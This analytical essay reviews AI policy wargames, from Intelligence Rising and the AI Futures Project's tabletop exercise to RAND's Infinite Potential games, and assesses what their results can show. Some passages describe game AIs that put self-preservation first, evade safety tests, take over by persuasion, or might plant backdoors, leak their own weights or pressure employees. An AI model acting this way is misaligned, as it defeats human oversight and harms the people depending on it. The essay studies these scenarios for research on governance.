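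The governments mostly reacted to events. Some of their players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. By the fourth turn, global stability had typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and the agreements they did reach often failed. After such an agreement, a facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat, and would make cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated.

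### Pausing early and delaying at the end

In some runs, players agreed to stop advancing AI before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, and used the time to check that existing systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe, though they call such pauses "perhaps less realistic".

No team in the 43 runs delayed deployment out of concern for safety, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice of waiting in almost all runs. Many players on the deploying teams were already worried about AI safety before they arrived, and some had spent the whole session talking about it.

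A hypothetical case with two teams shows why the timing of an agreement matters. Each team's system has a 0.6 probability of being safe if deployed now, and 0.9 after one more turn of safety research. The chance of a good ending is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if both deploy now and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if both wait. But if only one team waits, its rival may win first, and if this is the last turn, the waiting team has no later chance to win. An agreement reached several turns earlier avoids most of this problem, because no team is yet one die roll away from victory and everyone still has time to use the extra safety research.

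That makes the reported benefit of early pauses believable, but the runs don't establish it. Groups that agreed on a pause were probably more cooperative to begin with, and might have reached good endings without one. To measure the pause's own effect, someone would have to run the game with similar groups, starting some with a pause already in force and others without one. The designers' recollections also don't include how many runs had a pause, or how many of those still ended badly.

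### When the rules supply the result

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies "will race ahead and generate concerns" unless governments act early. They report that in most runs companies' progress outpaced the governments' ability to plan for it, a result that is partly due to this design.

The limit on actions adds to the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new products create three concerns per turn in one country, and that its government can resolve one concern per action. Even if the government spends both its actions on concerns every turn, it will have four unresolved concerns after four turns, though its players have made no mistakes. If it also uses actions to contest an election or respond to China, it falls behind faster.

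Some of the results did come from the players' choices. The rules allowed governments to regulate the pace of research or prepare for problems in advance, and most of them did neither. This is some evidence that people like these players, given two actions and half an hour, focus on immediate problems. It is much weaker evidence about a real government, which has thousands of officials and can work on more than two things in two years.

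The same separation can be made for other patterns.

| Reported pattern | Rule that helps to produce it | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind | Inventions create concerns unless governments act early; two actions a turn | Most governments did not act early |
| American politics disrupts agreements | The US team faces an election every second turn | New presidents dropped earlier policies |
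| Full nationalisation works in China but not in the West | American attempts need extra dice rolls | Teams chose to attempt it |
| Several winners make a bad ending likely | Each deployer rolls separately for safety | More than one team deployed |

When the American team tried to nationalise a company, meaning that the government would take it over, facilitators could require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawyers. These rules are sensible, but the designers wrote the difference between the two countries into the game, so its appearance in play is no evidence for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that nationalisation, especially together with international agreements, gave the best chance of a good ending, and they recommend that governments assess the option early. Part of that advantage may again be arithmetic,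 because if two teams merge and deploy one system instead of two, the chance of a good ending in the earlier example rises from 0.64 to 0.8.

The game's facilitators found that the Chinese team usually acted more predictably than the American team and gave safety a high priority. However, the American team had to change direction whenever an election changed the party in power, and the rules describe no comparable upheaval for China. Most players in Chinese leadership roles were also European or American. The facilitators observed that many players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even American citizens had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. The pattern probably reflects how Western students and AI researchers imagine Chinese leaders more than how those leaders would act.

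The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. A short timeline also kept the politics recognisable, since nobody knows how a government would act in 2080. In 2020 Avin and colleagues called the sped-up timeline a limitation and said that they stressed it in every debrief. Looking back in 2024, they found that the game's pace had been closer to what happened than their own estimates were.

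That is a fair answer about the speed of AI progress up to 2024. It doesn't support the other assumptions, since AI can advance as fast as predicted while governments respond better or worse than the rules allow. It is also only one success, and the people who made the assumption identified it afterwards.

Finally, the same three people designed the game, ran it, recalled it and wrote the paper. During play, they also decided how to judge the safety of a deployed system, and could announce an independent breakthrough that put several teams within reach of the final technology at once. This was one way the "several winners" pattern came about. A facilitator who expects a race can get one without cheating, by finding racing moves a little more plausible than others and remembering them better afterwards.

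Press coverage can overstate what the game shows. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, from March 2025, opens by saying that the project "validates growing alarm among many observers" about reckless competition. The game can show step by step how such a race might unfold, but it can't validate the alarm, because its designers started from many of the same worries and built in fast progress and lagging governments.

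Changing one rule at a time could show which patterns depend on the rules. If governments still reacted late when they had four actions per turn, it would seem much more likely that the delay reflects how people behave. If teams began to delay deployment when the game continued for two turns afterwards, it would seem more likely that they had not delayed before because the game was about to end.

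### What no delays in about 40 runs would show

The absence of any delay is probably the most memorable result and one of the few that can be quantified. "Almost all" of 43 is vague, so we can use 40 as a round figure for the runs in which a team had the choice, and assume at first that those runs were independent.

If teams delayed with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no delay in 40 independent runs would be (1 − *q*)⁴⁰. This is about 1.5 percent for *q* = 0.1 and about 45 percent for *q* = 0.02, so the result would be unlikely if one team in ten delayed but unsurprising if one in fifty did. The chance equals 5 percent, the usual cutoff, at *q* = 0.072. Forty independent runs without a delay would therefore suggest that fewer than about 7 percent of deploying teams delay, in this game and with players like these.

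The runs were not independent, though. Three facilitators offered the choice, presumably each in a habitual way, and they exchanged lessons between runs. Players were recruited by word of mouth, so many groups came from the same circles and could have heard how the game usually ends.

Statisticians have a standard correction for results that come in clusters. If each cluster has *m* members, and the correlation between members of the same cluster is *r*, then *n* results carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If we group the 40 runs into three clusters of about 13, one for each facilitator, and guess that *r* is 0.25, the divisor is about 4, so the runs are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. The upper limit on the rate of delay then rises from 7 percent to 26 percent. A higher correlation would raise it further, but nobody has measured the correlation.

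Corrections of this kind do not address three conditions common to all 40 runs: deploying safely was a way to win, the session was nearly over, and a bad roll had no consequence for the players beyond a gloomy closing story. Rubel's complaint about gambling on the final turn applies fully here. Another 400 runs under the same rules would make the estimate more precise for players of *Intelligence Rising* but would not bring it closer to the rate for company boards.

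The result still counts against the idea that caring about AI safety is enough to make people hold back at the last moment. The facilitators didn't push teams to deploy and reminded them that they could wait, and the players included people who planned careers in preventing this kind of accident. The result doesn't show whether a real chief executive, who has to answer to regulators, engineers and a board, would do the same.

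### The designers' answers and later versions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues raise most of these problems themselves. They say they may have steered the story, both openly and unintentionally, and that discussing the games with one another makes their recollections less independent. They note that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that players were mostly young, educated and affluent people in Europe and North America. They also disclose that roughly half the runs were unpaid and that clients paid the facilitators a fixed rate for the rest. As a remedy, they propose that other teams build and run their own games about AI and that all the teams compare their findings.

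Intelligence Rising has four teams, which is very few for a technology that affects the whole world. Its designers defend this by arguing that the power to steer AI is concentrated in a few companies and the states that govern them. In the game's free-form years, they tried adding teams without advanced AI research or the authority to regulate it, but those teams could do little and rarely changed the outcome. The argument is reasonable, but its weakness is that the facilitators also decided how much such teams could achieve. A facilitator who thought that a trade union or the European Union could stop a data centre would have seen different results.

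The designers concede more about start-ups, which appeared in the game only as sudden outside events, although by 2024 start-ups were producing the most innovative AI. The designers had chosen Microsoft largely because it invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. By March 2025 the teams had changed. Axios describes teams for governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with Google or another company added if there are enough players.

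Gruetzemacher told Axios that a new American government can greatly alter the race in the game, and that the same thing was happening in reality. The resemblance may be real, but the rules require an election every second turn, and a game that changes governments so often will resemble many possible years in American politics. A forecast recorded before the real election would have been a better test.

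Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity set up in 2022, now oversees the game, and the individual contributors transferred their rights to the charity in 2024. The team has been adding facilitators since 2023, so it should eventually be possible to see which patterns persist when the facilitator changes. At one participant's request, the designers wrote a separate rule for computing power, which earlier versions had treated as part of general research capacity.

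The "policy tree", introduced in 2023 and based on newer research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI, is the change that bears most directly on the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded all runs that used it from their study. They had attributed part of the governments' poor performance to players struggling to think of inventive regulations, which the tree presumably makes easier. If governments in the newer runs act earlier and stability falls more slowly, then the old pattern came partly from players' shortage of ideas. If governments act just as late, the limit on actions or the speed of the technology is the more likely cause. The comparison would be rough, because players in 2024 also knew far more about AI than players in 2020. Randomly assigning groups to play with or without the policy tree would remove that difficulty.

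## The AI Futures Project's exercise, in which someone plays the AI

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people in which a player acts as the AI, with goals that may or may not suit the other players. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, teams build the AI but nobody plays it, and a die roll usually determines whether it is safe. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Past players of its exercise include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

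### Why play begins in April 2027

Players start partway through *AI 2027*, a scenario that the project published in 2025. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than people. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. Both sides are using AI to speed up AI research.

The organisers start the exercise at this point in their scenario because, they say, no later period "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The AI Futures Project considers major government intervention unlikely before someone automates research engineering, and doubts that any company's security will be good enough to stop China in the near future. It also thought the race was tightening. It expects governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027, and the players have to decide on those moves.

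The exercise starts after a theft has already succeeded, whereas a team in *Intelligence Rising* has to attempt one and roll dice for the outcome. Starting there saves hours of play, but the exercise can't show whether better security or earlier regulation would have prevented the crisis.

The date has also slipped. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gives mid-2028 as his median forecast for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. The project argues in a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, that many of the dynamics it describes would be similar in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves during the takeoff than on when the takeoff happens. That may be true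 of the technology, but it is less convincing for the politics, since a crisis in 2030 would involve a different American president and governments would have had three more years to prepare.

Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In some, the governments react so little that they cede power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some runs and is misaligned in others, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Every run has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

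The AI Futures Project gives two figures for the number of runs: "more than a dozen" exercises that informed the written scenario, and "over 30 iterations" of the exercise. The first probably covers only the period before publication, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. The project doesn't say how many runs had each ending, so readers can't calculate how often each one occurred. Readers can also learn little about the players from how often superintelligence arrives, because AI in the exercise improves at the pace set in the scenario.

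### Playing something smarter than yourself

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people in which he played the AI. Adler is a former OpenAI researcher who had reviewed the written scenario before its release. Other players took the roles of the American president and the president's chief of staff, and a single player represented everyone who works on AI safety. A facilitator from the project guided the session, and players were supposed to pursue their characters' goals using what they knew about AI and national security. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable, including at training even more powerful AI systems.

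Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values. The AI could have shared humanity's values, but the roll determined that it did not. It was not evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity. Adler then had to work out how such an AI could succeed while the players representing the president and the safety community pursued their own goals.

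A participant in another session describes the AI player drawing its goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed ones, so the AI is not always a villain. If the other players don't know the result, they have to decide how far to trust an AI that might be helpful or might be waiting for a chance to pursue other goals. In that session, the AI strongly wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they looked mainly for blatant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

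Suppose that half of all draws produce a misaligned AI, and that a misaligned AI passes the safety tests 80 percent of the time and an aligned one 95 percent. After a pass, the chance that the AI is misaligned is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.475), or about 46 percent, so the players have learned almost nothing from the test. A game can let people experience this problem and try out responses, but it can't measure how likely a real system is to be misaligned, because the organisers choose the odds in the draw.

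The bigger difficulty is that no human can play the part accurately. Adler points out that he is "not actually a superintelligence" and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would have been. In September 2027 of the scenario, according to *AISN #51*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, the AI runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That equals 15 million people thinking without a break. The player has half an hour for a round covering three months, in which the copies would do 3.75 million years of thinking.

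Because a person plays the AI, somebody has to grant it abilities that its player lacks. If the AI tries to persuade the president, either the president's player has to give way to an ordinary person's argument, or the facilitator has to rule that the argument worked. The AI may be too weak because its player overlooks plans that a superhuman AI would find, or too strong because the facilitator rules in its favor whenever there is doubt. In the session with the power-seeking AI, it effectively took over by persuasion when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. By then, everyone who mattered needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited quarrels between the humans. The participant who described this was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as they are in these exercises.

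Other designers have had several people play the AI. In *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players, a team of three took the role. According to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer who attended a playtest, there was some confusion over whether the team represented a superintelligence or criminals using a powerful model. A commenter on the post suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, so that it could do far more at once than the players in human roles. A crowd would be faster and have more ideas, but it would still be limited to ideas that people can think of.

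Another commenter, who had played both *The Endgame* and an AI Futures exercise, wished the games responded accurately to creative strategies and were less limited by the game master's quick rulings. The commenter thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of *The Endgame* as from more than six hours of the AI Futures exercise.

One player also has to represent a whole population of AIs. In the session with the power-seeking AI, copies with different standing instructions often came into conflict. A critic objected that the future will probably hold thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. Someone involved in the game replied that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up 20 percent of the total at first and more than half at one point, and the five largest groups controlled roughly 90 percent of the world's computing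 power, money and access to powerful people. Representing the AIs as a handful of factions is reasonable if real computing power stays that concentrated, but the game can't test whether it will, because it assumes the concentration.

### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

That session was one of two variants the same participant played. In the first, which resembled a plan called "Plan A", the American government was far more worried about AI and more competent than the participant expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

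The participant's explanation is that the United States has more bargaining power because it has more computing power and more influence abroad. If it proposes a pause, China's alternative is probably to lose the race, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. A Chinese proposal doesn't put the same pressure on the United States. In the game, China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington.

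On this explanation, the outcome depends heavily on how seriously the American government takes the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that control of the whole future is worth 100 and that a pause removes the risk. If the government puts the risk at 20 percent and otherwise expects to win everything, racing is worth 80 to it, so it will refuse an equal split worth 50. If it puts the risk at 70 percent, racing is worth 30 and the equal split is attractive. In one variant, the role description specified how seriously the government took the risk, and in the other, the players based this on their view of the real American government.

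Even at 20 percent, an 85–15 split in the United States' favor would be better for both countries than a race that China loses. But a Chinese government that can't accept American dominance would have to reject that split, so China's failure may have been partly due to the role it was given.

Two runs are enough to reveal this obstacle to a pause, and anyone can examine the bargaining argument without playing again. But the results can't show how much difference a cautious government makes. If the variant had no effect and humans had an even chance of winning each run, this exact pair of results would still come up one time in four. The AI player's goals and the other players' skill may also have differed between the runs. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. It had little time, though, because play began about nine months before superintelligence, which is three rounds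 if each covers three months.

In the second run, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan even more important because its new chips now made up a larger share of the world's remaining stock. If Taiwan's monthly output equals 2 percent of the world's chip stock and strikes destroy four-fifths of that stock, the same output equals 10 percent of what remains.

### From game to scenario and back

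The team drew on its early exercises, which involved hundreds of people, when it wrote *AI 2027*, and then used the scenario as the starting point for later exercises. This risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the leading company often hid its progress from the government in the early games, and the team put this into the scenario. Later players who had read it might hide their progress because they thought that was how the story went. The pattern would then appear in both sets of games, even if it first arose only because of who happened to play in the early ones.

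The worry is right about everything the players are given. No number of runs can confirm that China will steal the weights or that AI will improve at the scenario's pace. But the players' later choices can still count against the scenario. In its two endings, the leading company either presses on, and humans eventually lose control, or slows down to build a safer system. Runs that end in a world war show that the same starting position can lead to a different outcome, at least in the game. Such a run is better evidence than one that matches the scenario, because people who have read the scenario already expect a match. The project could reduce this problem by giving some groups only the April 2027 position and by using facilitators who did not help write the scenario.

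The games can become evidence for the scenario, as in an exchange about the slowdown ending, in which the company restrains its misaligned AI, Agent-4. A reader asked why Agent-4 had not protected itself beforehand by hiding a backdoor in the company's network, letting a competitor steal its weights in a way it could deny, or leaking damaging information about employees who favoured caution. The team replied that none of this had happened in its wargames, possibly because the players lacked imagination. It accepted that the strategies were plausible, doubted that they were all low-risk, and called the objection the best it had received.

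If human players never try a plan, that is some evidence that people find it too risky or hard to think of. It is very weak evidence about a system that the scenario defines as better than any human at AI research. The reader had thought of three such plans without playing.

### Animal advocates in an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* left out teams that had neither advanced AI nor power over it, because such teams rarely changed anything. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures exercise to include such groups. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours in Warsaw. Some played advocates, funders, journalists or makers of meat substitutes, and others played governments, AI companies and the meat industry. The organisers had previously run the original exercise once and an earlier animal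 version once.

The scenario began in January 2029. China was introducing "Golden Wing", an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Advocates ran large campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa, but they had little effect on shoppers because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. An undercover investigation in China failed. Employees at a major AI company went on strike against the use of AI in animal farming, and this worked briefly. Then American companies announced AGI, the strikers became replaceable, and the government ordered their dismissal.

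Weaker actors had some successes. Advocates who had formed a coalition early coped better when major funders paused their support for some groups and the American government revoked or froze several organisations' charitable status. AI company employees who had become very rich gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars, thanks to relationships that funders had built beforehand. China offered a cage-free version of Golden Wing, but only after the European Union had blocked the original under its regulations. This suggests that advocates might do better by influencing a government that controls access to a market than by campaigning among shoppers.

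Sentient Futures concluded that food security overrode animal welfare whenever war or unemployment threatened, and that ordinary campaigns had no time to work. The game is a fair way to find such problems, but it has several flaws as a test of what weak actors can achieve. One participant said the animal groups were "woefully underprepared" and probably had no proper strategy. The organisers said that next time they would require more actions to be about animals, because so much play had gone into the AI race. Their scenario and the original exercise both include that race, so it is not surprising that all their runs moved towards conflict between the United States and China. Rerunning the game with advocates who have prepared a strategy would help show whether they lost because they were weak or because they were improvising.

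### The planned online version

In 2025 the project advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. It wanted a version that millions of people might eventually play, with language models playing the other characters so that no facilitator would be needed. The organisers expected the online version to look and feel very different from the original but convey similar content. One commenter advised them to allow any mix of people and language models from the start, because adding more human players later would be difficult.

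The project does not appear to have released the game. In April 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that the team was mostly busy with research and writing for its next big scenario. A different group, which had met in India in the summer of 2025, built a free, AI-run prototype for one player about misinformation during an election. The group presented it in *Rehearsing the Future* as a way to open up exercises that are usually expensive and limited to elites. An online AI Futures game would also help research, because software could record every decision in thousands of runs. Those records would be useful only if the language models played their characters believably, which researchers have begun to test separately.

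## RAND's games about government responses to advanced AI

RAND's games on advanced AI last two hours and usually present a simulated government with a single crisis, whereas the AI Futures Project's players follow an AI race for four hours, and one of them plays the AI. The main product of RAND's games is a list of things that real governments might want to have ready. Rich Girven, who works on the games at RAND, wrote in autumn 2025 that his team had run them 52 times with nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. He gave the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", though claims about what a government should prepare also need evidence.

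### The "Day After" method

In the early 1990s the US Air Force paid RAND to study what would happen if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Groups of 6 to 12 people played advisers to the American president. They started on "the day of" a critical change, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons, and then moved to "the day after" somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Finally they went back months or years to "the day before" and considered which policies could have prevented the crisis or limited the harm. At each step the group wrote the president a decision memo.

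The researchers wanted to know what the people who support defence policymaking in Washington were thinking. A review of published work would have missed everyone who doesn't publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They also worried that percentages from a questionnaire would look more precise than they were. They considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another the new nuclear power, but rejected it because each game might develop differently, making the players' proposals hard to compare.

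The organisers of a Day After exercise write the next step in advance, so every group faces the same crisis and researchers can compare the answers. However, players never find out whether their plan would have worked. The exercise is therefore closer to a "decision game" than to a full policy game, and Rubel, who wants moves and consequences in the transcript, might not call it a game at all. RAND calls it both a game and an exercise.

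This hardly mattered for the original purpose, which was to learn what defence experts in Washington thought, because what they said in the room was direct evidence of that. Many participants said that a large nuclear arsenal no longer gave the United States a net security benefit. Most leaned towards staying out of a nuclear war in South Asia, but the dominant view in the Korean and Middle Eastern exercises favoured military engagement. Millot and colleagues had chosen their 239 participants deliberately, and claimed no "statistical relevance" for the findings, only that they had uncovered the main schools of thought. They also published a count of participants by institution so that readers could judge the balance. In the Korean series, 27 of the 79 participants came from RAND.

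In 1995 RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports on six runs of an exercise in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. Participants concluded that the United States might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it, because an attack could look like an accident or the work of thrill-seeking hackers. Players in RAND's AI games faced the same problem thirty years later.

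### From nuclear weapons to AGI

RAND runs its current Day After games on a platform called Infinite Potential. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them mainly in advance. The government can still make contingency plans, and the games are meant to show which plans it needs.

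In the standard form, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. A subject expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response. In the second turn, the expert briefs them again, usually with worse news. At the end, they look back at their first response. The old "day before" step, in which players consider what somebody could have done earlier, is now optional.

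Players need no preparation and do only light role-play. They represent their department's interests but need not imitate a particular secretary of state. This makes the game easy to repeat with many kinds of people, which RAND wants because nobody knows whose experience will be relevant.

Note-takers listen for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are the judgements on which the players' recommendations depend. Capabilities are those the players wish the government had, and playbooks are plans they wish someone had already written.

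### Robot Insurgency in four runs

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. One week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

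In the first turn, all four groups tried to work out who had attacked, because their response depended on it. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications better and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

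All four groups also wanted to shut down machines that could be dangerous, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to get perhaps hundreds of companies, some of them foreign, to act together. No group had a list of the companies. For infrastructure, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The players in 1995 had broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence. The later groups may have been keener on shutdowns because a robot that could kill somebody is easier to give up than a telephone network.

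In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI agents, but none knew how. Ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Players asked for an analysis of the agents' psychology to help someone try to communicate with them. In each run, some players argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and wanted a plan for developing them quickly even while under attack.

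Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought the threat was serious enough for people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

| What players asked for | Runs | Feature of the scenario behind the request |
|---|---|---|
| Fast attribution of attacks | 4 | The first briefing withheld the attacker's identity |
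| Ways to shut down selected machines | 4 | The attack worked through vehicles, drones and robots |
| Means of striking back at the AI | 4 | The agents were taking over factories |
| Backups for systems such as finance, food and health care | 4 | The agents had spread through digital systems |
| A back channel to China | 4 | The agents were active worldwide |
| Plans for communicating with the public | 2 | The attack caused deaths and widespread disruption |
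| Communications the AI could not compromise | 1 | The agents had spread through digital systems |

The request in the last row may be the most useful. All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the networks needed for it. A single run can reveal this kind of neglected problem, and it shouldn't be ranked last because the other three groups missed it.

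### The later scenarios

In *Two Moonshots*, players first learn that China will spend $200 billion on an attempt to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, over six runs, players' recommendations depended on their beliefs about AGI. Players more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. How much time players thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI, and the game could not show which players were right.

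*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an accidentally released virus, designed with AI, causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed over whether AI fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse, and whether to restrict the AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

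RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond. They worried that state and local officials would face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. They also thought the United States and its allies lacked a good way to attribute such campaigns jointly.

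RAND also reports that players "found" that hostile messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. A discussion among people playing cabinet members cannot establish this, because there was no audience whose reactions anyone could measure and the scenario already included the grievances that China was exploiting. The players may well be right, but showing it would require surveys or experiments with real audiences.

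RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026, using the scenarios "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist regulation. Slowing AI adoption might protect social stability at home but lose ground to China, and no group found an easy way to avoid this trade-off.

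Players pointed out that a government that relies heavily on wage taxes loses revenue when companies replace workers, just as more people need support. Suppose wage taxes provide 70 percent of revenue. If total wages fall by 20 percent and tax rates stay the same, total revenue falls by 14 percent unless taxes on profits and other income make up the difference. A finance ministry could examine this problem with its own tax model without accepting the game's scenario.

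Another RAND report, on loss of control, is the broadest in subject matter and combines 26 games held from June 2025 to February 2026. Two of its five scenarios are about energy, one in Europe (European Energy) and one in Korea (Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula). The other three are Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. Robot Insurgency, which would seem to belong with them, has its own report. The loss-of-control report covers what institutions would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control all came under threat, both the preparations they should make beforehand and the decisions they would face once the crisis began. A further RAND report combines 17 games held in Europe or using European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, and identifies the capabilities and playbooks that players thought Europe would need.

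### Counting the games

These totals overlap, so adding them up gives too large a number.

| Series | Games | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | None apparent |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | None apparent |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Europe, if any took place there |
| Societal warfare | 7 | None apparent |
| Loss of control | 26 | Economic disruption; Europe |
| Economic and social disruption | 26 | Loss of control; Europe |
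| Europe | 17 | Any series with European games |

The reported totals add up to 96 games, but some games may be counted more than once. The Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both of the 26-game reports, whose dates overlap for nine months. If each of the five loss-of-control scenarios had at least one game, up to 22 of the 26 games in the loss-of-control report could be Business and Civil Society games, and the economic report could include all 22. The two reports would then describe 30 different games instead of 52. All 17 European games could also be among those 30, since the loss-of-control series includes European Energy and the economic series had European players. That would leave 57 different games. The true number is probably between 57 and 96.

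The overlap in sessions matters when the same finding appears in several reports. If the loss-of-control and economic reports both conclude that governments need better ways to deal with AI companies, part of that agreement may come from a single remark made in a session that both reports used. RAND plans to look for needs that recur across scenarios, and could avoid counting the same remark twice by numbering its sessions and publishing a list of which reports use each one.

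### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Most Infinite Potential games mix officials, former officials and researchers. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, tried the Day After method with senior government policymakers only. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. These sessions belong to a different programme, so they appear to be separate from the 17 European games.

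The crisis involves FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has public funding and political backing from the players' own government. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this no longer helps much because criminals can use the competitor's model instead.

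This second turn takes away the players' most obvious tool, whereas the one in Robot Insurgency introduces information that resolves the main dispute of the first turn. The government also has a reason not to act, because restricting FlowGPT would damage a national asset and mean admitting that it had backed the wrong company. A Principals Committee facing rogue AI agents has no comparable stake in protecting them.

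Shamir and colleagues report that, without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Because this delay happened during play, it is slightly better evidence than a request for a capability. It suggests that a ministry would benefit from writing down its triggers, though real officials would also have existing procedures and more than a couple of hours. Participants found specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad public warnings.

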